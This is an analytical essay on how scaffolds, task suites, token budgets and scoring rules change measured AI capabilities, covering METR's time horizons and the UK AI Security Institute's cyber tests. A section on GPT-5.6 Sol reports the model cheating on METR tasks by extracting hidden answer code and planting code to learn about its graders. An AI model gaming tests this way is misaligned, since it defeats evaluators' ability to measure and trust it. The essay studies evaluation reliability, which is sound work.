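DeepMind has since moved to harder tasks and a different way of interpreting the results. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) describe 50 challenges from an outside supplier, chosen partly because they were not public and so less likely to be in training data. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11, including 4 of the 28 medium challenges and 1 of the 12 hard ones. The researchers concluded that current models mainly help attackers work faster and at larger scale, without enabling breakthroughs. Gemini 2.0 Flash's score is better evidence that AI hacking ability is modest than Gemini 1.0's score on high-school exercises, though it too is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

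The framework divides real attacks into stages, identifies those that require a lot of resources, and assesses how much a model could reduce the resources needed. Google DeepMind used the same approach in its later report on Gemini 3 Pro.

InterCode-CTF remained in use for a time. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) has an entry, apparently for a Gemini model, that lists the benchmark as the easy tier, below an in-house set and professional-level challenges from the training site Hack The Box. The model reached neither of the two cyber capability thresholds, but it crossed an early-warning threshold for helping human attackers.

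The safety report for Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) has a separate section on elicitation, but Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *Gemini 4 Argon: The Model and Safety Cards* that he often had no way to tell what the report's results meant. InterCode-CTF is still useful for weaker systems. *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks* (2026) uses it to test language models small enough to run locally.

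## How much METR and others gained from better agents

Project Naptime and Palisade's agent both replaced set-ups that had limited the models, for instance by not letting them run programs or by ending the task too soon. Their large gains may not carry over to scaffolds that already work well. METR has tested this several times since 2024 and has found small gains or none, except with one early reasoning model.

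### METR's experiment on GPT-4

In March 2024, METR published an experiment on GPT-4 that aimed to estimate how much its example protocol should add to a model's score to account for later improvements in training and scaffolds.

METR first compared three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4: the base version, the first public release and the June 2023 update. All three ran in the same basic scaffold, with a command line and Python. METR then kept the June version and improved the scaffold in three steps. It switched to OpenAI's format for calling tools, then added web browsing, file editing and other tools. In the last step, GPT-4 proposed eight actions at every turn, and a second copy of the model, fine-tuned on 8,947 human ratings, picked the best one. METR left out GPT-4 Turbo because it probably had a different base model.

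The test had 195 tasks, none of which METR had used to develop its agents. Scores levelled off before agents used up their token budget.

| Model version | Scaffold | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 base | Basic | 5% ± 2 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | Basic | 30% ± 6 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | METR's best | 38% ± 6 |

OpenAI's post-training (its work on the model after the initial training on text) therefore added about 25 points, or 26 by METR's unrounded figure. METR's own work added another 8 points, a gain that was not statistically significant.

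The better scaffold may still have raised the score, but the experiment was too small to show by how much. If the errors in the two scores were independent, the gain would be 8 points, give or take about 8.5 (√(6² + 6²)), so anything from zero to 16 points would fit the data.

The 26-point difference is also less reliable than it looks. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, so under-elicitation partly explains its 5% score. METR also kept some groups of tasks only after an agent using GPT-4 Turbo had solved at least one task in the group, which may exaggerate the differences between agents of about that strength. On the other hand, METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service and left many obvious techniques untried. It expected "substantial headroom to remain".

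Few of the tasks resembled dangerous work. Question answering and reasoning made up about 60% of the weighting, and only two tasks involved hacking. METR thought dangerous abilities might have more room for easy improvement, because OpenAI had probably put less effort into training for them.

METR had struggled to improve on a plain scaffold. It also tried two open-source agents, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct built with the LangChain software library, but both did noticeably worse than METR's simplest agent with the same model.

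### A reasoning model in the wrong scaffold

Six months later METR tested o1-preview, the reasoning model that Palisade would use for planning. METR got access to an early version on 26 August 2024 and to o1-preview itself on 3 September, and finished testing on 9 September. OpenAI (2024) described the results in the model's system card.

In METR's basic scaffold, o1-preview did worse than models that were already public. It struggled to use tools and to respond when something went wrong, although it wrote good code in a single step and made sensible plans. METR then adapted the scaffold to those strengths, so that it chose among several options at each step and had o1-preview advise other models. This agent performed about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best public model, did in METR's standard scaffold.

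The same changes had smaller and mixed effects on other models, so this is another case where the protocol's effect depends on the model. Someone who had used only the old scaffold would have concluded that OpenAI's new model was less capable than its earlier ones. A problem with the adapted score is that it measures a team of models rather than o1-preview alone.

METR declined to put an upper limit on what the model could do because a little work on the scaffold had raised performance substantially, and most of the remaining failures were probably "spurious", with only a small share seeming to reflect fundamental limits. OpenAI rated the model's autonomy risk as low based on its own tests.

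### Claude Code and Codex

METR originally built its Triframe scaffold for o1-preview. Before each action, one copy of the model gives strategic advice, several others propose actions, and more copies rate those proposals. METR's other default scaffold is a much simpler ReAct loop.

Programmers mostly use products such as Claude Code and Codex rather than ReAct or Triframe. Anthropic and OpenAI have optimised these products for their own models, so one might expect METR's scaffolds to hold the models back. In February 2026, METR reported a test of this on the tasks it uses to measure time horizons. It had already measured Claude Opus 4.5 with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe, so it ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex for comparison.

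To estimate uncertainty, METR repeatedly resampled the results at random and recalculated the time horizons. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. Codex may therefore have been slightly worse than Triframe, but neither difference was statistically significant. Earlier trials with other models had shown no major improvement.

METR checked for faults that might have handicapped the commercial tools. It found that the scoring code had marked some correct answers wrong because of stray spaces or line breaks, and corrected those scores. It also raised Claude Code's token budget from 8 million to 32 million, which barely changed the result.

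Some of the failures suggest why these tools had no advantage. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering to do more, although there was no user to respond. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code identified its solution as poor at the last step of its plan but submitted it anyway. People normally use these products interactively and can step in at such moments, but METR's tests give the agent no human help.

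The commercial tools also had a harder comparison to win because each was compared with the better of METR's two default scaffolds for its model. In preliminary runs, Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 did better with Triframe.

METR tested GPT-5 but not GPT-5-Codex, a related model that may work much better in Codex. METR doubted that using GPT-5-Codex would more than double the time horizon. That limit is loose for a safety decision, because nearly doubling a 40-minute horizon would take a model past the one-hour cut-off that METR proposed in 2024.

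### The objection about real use

*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a post from April 2026, argued that METR's results had understated the best available systems since May 2025. It attributed much of the practical progress in AI coding during 2025 to Claude Code and Codex rather than to new models. The post originally claimed that METR had never tested these tools, but later added a correction, and a METR staff member confirmed the tests in a reply. Another commenter still found the result surprising because Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, seems to show large differences between scaffolds.

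Another complaint in the post was that METR's confidence intervals are so wide that the test can't distinguish models that users find obviously different. If so, the test could also miss a useful improvement in a scaffold. The METR staff member replied that most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, so differences between models are generally significant. The same reasoning should apply to two scaffolds that attempt the same tasks. But the staff member agreed that METR's small number of very long tasks was a real problem.

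I think the objection is right on one point, which the February test could not address. METR measured models working alone, and a skilled person steering Claude Code may achieve much more than either would separately. METR's result is the relevant one for the risk that a model acts without supervision, but it may seriously underestimate the risk that a hacker uses the model as an assistant.

When METR evaluated models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, it spent about one working day eliciting each model's abilities, less than it had spent on some earlier models. It warned that other scaffolds might do much better than its own scaffold, Triframe.

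### Larger gaps on general-ability tests

Two other studies report gaps of around 30 points. Both use tests of general ability, so they bear on dangerous capabilities only indirectly.

In June 2026, Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, compared three scaffolds on questions that require web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Starace, an independent researcher, ran five models on 139 questions from the two easier levels of the GAIA benchmark, with three attempts at each. One scaffold was ReAct. In the "planner-actor-rater" scaffold, the model plans, acts and judges its own answer in separate roles. In "planner-then-executor", it writes a plan without tools and then follows it. The results for the harder of the two levels were:

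| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor | Largest gap | Largest gap, faulty runs dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 42.6% | 22.5% | 20 points | 26 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 62.0% | 59.7% | 10 points | 22 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 69.8% | 65.5% | 14 points | 28 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% | 17 points | 17 points |
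| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% | 6 points | 6 points |

The headline figure of 28 points is the gap for Opus after Starace dropped runs affected by a software fault. Of the 6,255 planned runs, 348 failed to finish, mostly because Anthropic's system returned an error code that its own software couldn't read. All 348 used Anthropic's models, and half of the 30 combinations of model, scaffold and level are incomplete. If the faulty runs count as failures, the gap is 14 points. Dropping them assumes that they would have gone as well as the others, which is too optimistic if the fault was more common on hard questions. The true gap is probably between 14 and 28 points.

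A more basic problem with the 28-point gap is that ReAct had different tools from the other scaffolds. It had a web browser where they had a search tool, and it lacked their text editor. Opus's scores with the planner-actor-rater and planner-then-executor scaffolds, which shared the same tools, differed by only 1 to 4 points, depending on how the faulty runs are treated. Most of Opus's 28-point gap could therefore come from the tools rather than from how the scaffold organises the work.

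For other models, the scaffold's organisation does seem to matter. With identical tools, Haiku scored 20 points higher in the planner-actor-rater scaffold, while Gemini scored 11 points higher in planner-then-executor. Gemini's result is easier to interpret because all its runs finished. More tool calls don't explain the gains, since ReAct averaged 22 per attempt at this level and the other two scaffolds averaged 9 and 6.

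Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. Without the faulty runs, this held for Anthropic's models on the easier questions, where the gap between scaffolds fell from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. Opus solved at least 80% of these questions in every scaffold, so a better scaffold could add little. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, with no sign of shrinking. GPT-5.5's scores varied by only 6 points across scaffolds, even on the harder questions. The evidence supports Starace's statement that the gap is "not guaranteed to shrink as models improve", but not the stronger claim that it never shrinks.

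The results also show a limit of bridge runs, because even a shared scaffold can favour one model. On the harder questions, Opus scored about 21 points below GPT-5.5 when both used ReAct, but 6 points above it when both used the planner-actor-rater scaffold and the faulty runs were dropped.

Starace turned reasoning off for every model to save money. A scaffold that makes the model write a plan may replace some of the missing reasoning, so the gaps might be smaller in normal use.

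The other large gap comes from *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025), which tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to repair. In a simple scaffold with a command line, Python and a file editor, the model fixed 33% of the bugs. The best public agent known to use the same model had fixed 62.2%.

That isn't a controlled comparison, because the 62.2% is another team's leaderboard entry. Pimpale and colleagues don't state which version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that team used, but this probably matters little, because in their own tests the October 2024 version scored 33% and the June version 27% with the same scaffold. The bigger difference is that leaderboard agents typically use more inference compute and include instructions written for that benchmark.

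Pimpale and colleagues predicted that models would reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026 with the best scaffolds, and in January 2028 with a simple one. Using the simple scaffold's scores to forecast the frontier would have put that milestone almost two years later.

### What could reconcile the findings

How much a better agent raises scores depends largely on how bad the first scaffold was. The basic loop on InterCode-CTF and METR's first scaffold for o1-preview both had faults that testers could easily fix, and fixing them raised scores a lot. But METR's basic GPT-4 agent and its current defaults already let a model act, see the result and try again, so further improvements were harder to find.

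That can't explain the SWE-bench gap, because Pimpale and colleagues' simple scaffold also avoided the obvious pitfalls. Tuning to the test is a better explanation. Teams competing on a public leaderboard can spend months adjusting an agent to its tasks, as Palisade did on a smaller scale with InterCode-CTF. METR kept its 2024 tasks separate from its development work, and Anthropic and OpenAI presumably didn't design their coding products around METR's tests. Tuning does improve performance on the benchmark, but the gains may not transfer to other work.

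Pimpale and colleagues' forecasts for Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, fit this explanation. For January 2026, they predicted scores of 55% with a simple scaffold and 66% with the best ones. They thought this 11-point gap was smaller than the 33-point gap on SWE-bench Verified because far fewer people had worked on eliciting performance on Cybench. If so, a small gap between ordinary and best published scores may only mean that little work has gone into elicitation. This is a particular concern for dangerous-capability tests, because many are private.

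Scores also depend on how well the scaffold suits the model. Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe, while switching between the same two GAIA scaffolds moved Haiku's and Gemini's scores in opposite directions. METR used the better of two default scaffolds for each model, which removes some of the variation that Starace measured by running every model in every scaffold.

There is no standard number of points to add to an old score. A 2024 result might rise by less than 10 points today if its scaffold suited the model, but it might double if the scaffold was a poor match. The logs of the original runs are usually the best guide. If most failures were spurious, the score was probably far too low. If most were reasoning errors, a new scaffold is less likely to help, although more inference compute or further training still might.

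## METR's Time Horizon 1.1: 14 of 33 models re-estimated

In January 2026, METR changed the test behind its time horizons and re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had already scored. The revision lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised GPT-5's by 55%. On the hacking exercises, by contrast, re-testing an old model under better conditions had raised its score. The main reason for this difference is that METR mostly changed the tasks, while Project Zero and Palisade had mostly changed the elicitation.

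### How METR fits a time horizon

METR introduced the time-horizon method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The main figure is the 50% horizon, which is how long people typically take on tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. It does not measure how long the model itself works. METR's web page tracking the results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, notes that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete.

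METR first needs to know how long each task takes a human. It pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to make timed attempts at the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If nobody has succeeded or tried, a researcher estimates the time.

Testers then choose a scaffold for the model and fix spurious failures on a small set of development tasks. After that they run the model on the separate test tasks, usually six to eight times each, and mark every attempt as a pass or a fail. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which can be written as

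p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose that h is 60 minutes and β is 1. The model should then succeed on 67% of attempts at 30-minute tasks and 33% of attempts at two-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), or 15 minutes.

These are averages over tasks of similar length. On tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

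METR calculates a confidence interval by resampling both the tasks and the attempts at them, as in its scaffold tests. The interval often runs from half the estimate to twice the estimate. When Claude Opus 4.5 had a measured horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, a main author of METR's original paper wrote that he had "no idea" whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

### What changed in January 2026

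METR calls the original version Time Horizon 1.0 and the new one Time Horizon 1.1. The new version has 228 tasks, up from 170. METR added 73 tasks and removed 15. It also changed the task definition, the human time or both for another 53. Most of the removals and changes dealt with confusing instructions, scoring errors or tasks that a model could easily pass by exploiting a loophole.

The new suite has 31 tasks that take a human eight hours or more, up from 14, which narrowed the intervals for strong models. The upper bound for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times its horizon to 2.3 times. But METR had timed humans on only five of the 31 long tasks, compared with six of the original 14, so the horizons of the best models now depend heavily on estimated times.

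METR also moved its tests from Vivaria, software it had built in 2023, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. Both programs run the tasks and record the results. The move changed the scaffold and its prompts somewhat, which could affect how much of their ability the models showed.

### Which models METR left out

Some of the 19 models METR left out were no longer publicly available. Others, such as GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, would have needed major changes to the scaffold before they could call tools. METR skipped some because they had been far behind the best models at release, so they were unlikely to change the trend.

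METR ran o1-preview and the March 2023 version of GPT-4 on the new tasks in Vivaria before their developer withdrew the models, but never ran them on those tasks in Inspect. Even the revised series therefore mixes results from two kinds of test software.

To extend the new trend back to 2019, METR combined the old horizons for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with the new ones for later models. In the combined trend, horizons double every 196 days, exactly as in the old one. Both trends use the same three early scores, which makes their agreement less reassuring. Still, reusing those scores has little effect on the long-run trend. The same METR author points out that the slope would barely change whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds.

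The join matters more for comparisons between neighbouring models. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) puts GPT-3.5's horizon at about 30 seconds. The first GPT-4's horizon was eleven times as long on the old suite, at 5.4 minutes, but is only seven times as long on the joined line, at 3.5 minutes. Nobody has tested GPT-3.5 on the new tasks, and its horizon might be shorter on them too.

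### The revised scores

METR's table of changes gives both horizons for seven models. The values are in minutes, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Model | Time Horizon 1.0 | Time Horizon 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | +7% |
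| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

Re-testing lowered the oldest scores in the table, including GPT-4's, and raised all the others. Old scores are therefore not always too low, and adjusting GPT-4's upwards to compare it with newer models would have moved it in the wrong direction.

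METR attributes most of the changes to the new task suite and to random variation between runs. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 supports this, because its horizon fell by 35% even though METR used Vivaria both times. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so the two versions measure slightly different things. The drop therefore doesn't show that METR had overstated what GPT-4 could do on the original tasks.

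The percentages also exaggerate how much GPT-4's performance changed. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 26 models on the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly any harder for the models. All four GPT-4 values lie in that range, where a small change in the success rate can change the horizon a lot. GPT-5's increase lies outside it and probably reflects a larger difference in measured performance.

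Comparing scores across the two versions is misleading. The time horizon grew 26-fold from the March 2023 GPT-4 to GPT-5 on the old version and 61-fold on the new one. Comparing GPT-4's published score from the old version with GPT-5's from the new one gives a 40-fold increase, which matches neither version's result.

The doubling time for models released since 2023 also fell, from 165 days to 131. METR describes this as 20% faster progress, but 20% is the reduction in doubling time, and the growth rate rose by about 26%. In a year, the horizon would grow about 4.6-fold at the old rate and 6.9-fold at the new one. For models released since 2024, the doubling time fell from 109 days to 89.

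The new figure of 131 days falls inside the old confidence interval of 129 to 211 days. METR warns that this is not very reassuring, because the interval shows how much the result might change with an entirely new set of tasks, and most of the tasks stayed the same.

*METR Time Horizons*, a post on the update, says the most relevant news is that METR now estimated much faster AI progress than before. Part of this change came from re-measuring models that had been out for months or years and had not improved in the meantime.

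### Tasks and software, separated for three models

METR ran GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 on both task suites and in both programs, which fills all four cells of the kind of table that published reports usually leave half empty. The horizons in minutes were:

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 (4.2–18.1) | 6.0 (2.8–12.4) | 6 (3–12) | 5 (3–10) |
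| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (29–94) | 59 (27–114) | 56 (32–90) | 57 (30–101) |
| o3 | 94 (49–171) | 78 (39–150) | 116 (72–192) | 119 (73–201) |

The last column differs by two or three minutes from METR's main table for o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

For o3, the whole revision added 25 minutes. If we change the software first, the horizon falls by 16 minutes, from 94 to 78, and the new tasks then add 41. If we change the tasks first, they add 22 minutes, from 94 to 116, and the software adds another 3. So the software either cost o3 16 minutes or gained it 3, depending on the order. The interaction between tasks and software is

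(119 − 116) − (78 − 94) = 19 minutes,

which is most of the total change.

GPT-4o shows the same problem in a simpler form, with its horizon falling by about 4 minutes in total. Either change alone lowers it from 9.2 minutes to about 6, so whichever we make first appears to account for about three-quarters of the fall. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet there is almost no difference to attribute, since all four values lie between 56 and 59 minutes.

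METR concludes that the software accounts for a relatively small share of the revisions. For o3, this is clearly right if the calculation changes the tasks first, but doubtful if it changes the software first. Nobody can make the same calculation for GPT-5, which had the largest increase, because METR didn't publish all four values for it.

All four of o3's intervals contain all four of its values, so judging by the intervals alone, the 19-minute difference could easily be chance. But the intervals allow for a different choice of tasks, whereas each comparison of the two programs used the same tasks. A paired test, which compares the programs task by task, is therefore more sensitive. On the old suite, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria under this test. METR took this as reasonable evidence that its older scaffold had elicited slightly better performance from those two models.

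New test software therefore doesn't guarantee better elicitation. On the old tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 minutes in Vivaria to 164 in Inspect, while Opus 4.5's fell from 289 to 270. METR found no significant advantage for Vivaria with either model in a paired test.

Token budgets also varied within the original series. METR had chosen a limit of two million tokens because it seemed high enough not to constrain any model, and agents' scores levelled off well before it. Soon after o3's release in April 2025, a reader pointed out that o3 appeared to have 16 million tokens per task and Claude 3.7 Sonnet only two million. A METR staff member replied that the two-million limit might already be out of date, though he mostly did not expect a larger budget to help. METR now checks after each evaluation whether the model had enough tokens, which is safer than relying on a limit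 that was generous for earlier models.

### The correction of March 2026

About five weeks after the revision, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves. The calculation used regularization, a common statistical technique, to penalize steep slopes, and the penalty was strong enough to make every curve too shallow.

The mistake had raised the 50% horizons of the best models and tended to lower those of the weakest. A strong model passes most of the tasks in the suite, so its curve crosses 50% beyond the middle of the data, and flattening the curve moves the crossing point towards longer tasks. A weak model's curve crosses 50% before the middle, so flattening moves the crossing point towards shorter tasks. Correcting the mistake on 3 March reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less. The January figures, including those in both tables above,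 predate the correction.

METR could make this correction by refitting the curves to stored results, even for models that developers had since withdrawn. The change of tasks required new runs.

Fixing the penalty did not make the horizons of the strongest models reliable. Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of about 12 hours, and Lee reports an interval of 5 to 66 hours. When METR counted all the model's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as successes, the estimate fell to 9 hours despite the better record, because the curve no longer had to stay shallow to account for a few failures on easy tasks. Leaving out the publicly available tasks reduced the estimate to about 7 hours. Anthropic said it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspects that the drop mostly shows how much a handful of tasks can affect the estimate.

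The growth trend is more reliable than any single model's horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3 if the human times contained a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people. An error that shifts every model's horizon by the same factor doesn't change the growth rate, but it does matter when a developer compares one model with a fixed threshold. METR's revision raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon from 56 minutes to 60, exactly the one-hour cut-off that METR proposed in 2024 for a rougher version of the measure. With an interval of 32 to 106 minutes, it isn't possible to tell from either score whether the model was above or below the cut-off.

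### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

The scoring rule can affect a model's result more than anything METR changed in January. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the Time Horizon 1.1 tasks and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run with its ReAct scaffold. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In another, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests that would grade it.

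The same runs give three very different horizons:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. METR does not regard any of them as a robust measurement.

Each treatment has a drawback. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Discarding the attempts removes all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. Counting them as successes credits the model with solving problems it avoided, although finding a way round a test may itself be a worrying skill.

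The 11.3-hour estimate is the natural one to compare with earlier models because METR treated their cheating as failure too. But this rule lowers the score of a model that often cheats much more than that of one that rarely does, so the comparison could understate GPT-5.6 Sol's progress. METR adds that the wording of the prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats. A developer could change the score by changing either the model's behaviour or the instructions, without changing the model's underlying ability.

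METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. It based this judgment on other benchmark results from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

### After Time Horizon 1.1

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the enlarged suite as nearly saturated only weeks after its release. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker in May, it warned that the suite's measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. For its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) based its capability testing on five difficult tasks, including a restricted version of a public contest to train a small language model quickly.

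METR released an updated time-horizon plot on 20 November 2026. The update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take humans far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. On the same day, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's evidence on abilities that could speed up AI research and described those abilities as getting harder to measure.

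Some of the new tasks require judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. A model that does well on software tasks may do badly on tasks like this, so adding them to the suite could change old and new models' horizons by different amounts, as the new tasks did in January.

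## The UK AI Security Institute's token cap on cyber tests

When METR changed its tasks, it had to re-estimate old models to keep its trend going. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) avoided this with its hacking tests by giving every model the same small token budget, even after newer models could benefit from much larger ones. AISI has also published results at budgets 20 and 40 times as large, so we can check how much the small budget lowers scores.

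### Why AISI keeps the cap

The series uses AISI's "narrow" cyber suite, self-contained tasks in which a model must find and exploit a weakness, for example by reverse-engineering a program or attacking a website. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It then calculates each model's time horizon, the length of task, measured in expert time, at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes.

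AISI caps each attempt at 2.5 million tokens. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), AISI explained that a constant limit makes results comparable over time but "understates what frontier models can do". Its simple scaffold also leads to underestimates of their capabilities.

The cap also keeps the test usable, because an 80% horizon can't be calculated for a model that almost never fails. AISI found that success rates were too high to calculate one without the cap.

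A budget of 2.5 million tokens can run out quickly because an agent usually rereads its history before every action, and all of that reading counts towards the budget. With 100,000 tokens of history, an agent would use up the budget in 25 actions.

The capped series tests each model under the same token limit so that new scores can be compared with earlier ones. It therefore can't show how much an attacker with a larger token budget could get out of a model.

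### The 4.7-month doubling time

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the cyber time horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months, counting from the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024. The first rate would multiply the horizon by about 2.8 in a year, and the second by about 5.9. Leaving out any one model still gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The revised estimate is also close to the 4.2 months that AISI calculated from METR's results on software tasks.

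Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then scored well above both trends. AISI couldn't tell whether these scores were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend, partly because the suite had become too easy. Only six tasks take a human eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt within the cap. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the cap.

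GPT-5.5's failures on the sixth task are a very clear case of under-elicitation, because the model itself did not have to change for it to succeed. Mythos Preview's results suggest a different problem, that the suite was no longer hard enough for the best models even with a deliberately low token cap.

### Tests at 50 million tokens

By then AISI had already measured the effect of larger budgets. In March 2026 it published *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with Irregular, the security company that later tested Astra for OpenAI. Each organisation tested models released before and during November 2025 on some of its private hacking tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns.

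A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so a long run needs some way to manage its history. AISI used context compaction, which condenses earlier parts of the run so the model can keep track of them and continue. Irregular did something similar.

Both older and newer models improved with larger token budgets, and the newer ones improved more. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solvable only with a budget between 10 and 50 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million, four times the cap, would have recorded all of these as failures.

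Small budgets were reasonable for earlier models. According to AISI, those models lost track of what they had done and failed to recover from mistakes, so longer runs mostly cost more without achieving more. The newer models could productively use budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allowed, so the same cap understated their capabilities much more than it had those of earlier models.

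The study covers only hacking, and its samples were too small to give precise success rates. AISI and Irregular compared models with the same type of scaffold, but they could not say exactly how much of the gain came from the scaffold and how much from the model.

### What a logarithmic gain means

In AISI's tests, success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. To show why the budget matters, AISI gives a hypothetical example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million.

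Going from 2 to 50 million is a 25-fold increase, or log₂ 25 ≈ 4.64 doublings. The score rises by 25 points, so each doubling adds 25 / 4.64 ≈ 5.4 points:

score ≈ 5 + 5.4 × log₂(budget / 2 million).

This gives 6.7% at AISI's cap of 2.5 million tokens, 17.5% at 10 million and about 35% at 100 million. If a developer set a capability threshold at 20%, the model would cross it at about 14 million tokens but score 13 percentage points below it at AISI's cap.

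Each 5.4-point gain takes twice as many extra tokens as the one before. The first takes 2 million extra tokens per attempt, and the last one before the total reaches 50 million takes 25 million.

The straight line comes from averaging over many tasks. Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* (2026), examined tasks individually and found that a model's chance of solving a task rises over a fairly narrow range of token budgets on a logarithmic scale. One task might become solvable at around 500,000 tokens and another at around 20 million. If these points are spread evenly along the scale, each doubling of the budget makes a similar number of additional tasks solvable, and the average rises smoothly.

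The line can't continue forever, because extra tokens stop helping once a suite has no more tasks within the model's ability. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found a related pattern on four other benchmarks. With small budgets, several agents improved faster than they would have through repeated independent attempts, but their gains slowed to at most logarithmic as the budget grew. Extending a steep early curve could therefore overestimate what a model would do with a very large budget.

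### How much a success costs

Single attempts with large token budgets were affordable. At AISI's 50-million-token limit, the average run cost about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. Irregular's averages ranged from under $1 for easy challenges to about $20 for most hard ones, and a few approached $100. Testing becomes expensive because evaluators have to repeat many tasks several times.

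Irregular proposed measuring cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. For example, ten attempts at $10 each with three successes cost about $33 per success. With a very small budget, almost every attempt fails, so the cost per success is high. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when most of the extra money goes to runs that have already gone wrong. AISI and Irregular found this pattern in their data, and AISI suggests using the low point to choose a budget.

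The budget with the lowest cost per success is a sensible guide to what an attacker with many possible targets would spend. An attacker set on one particular system has a reason to spend more, so a test of the most a model can do should also go beyond that budget.

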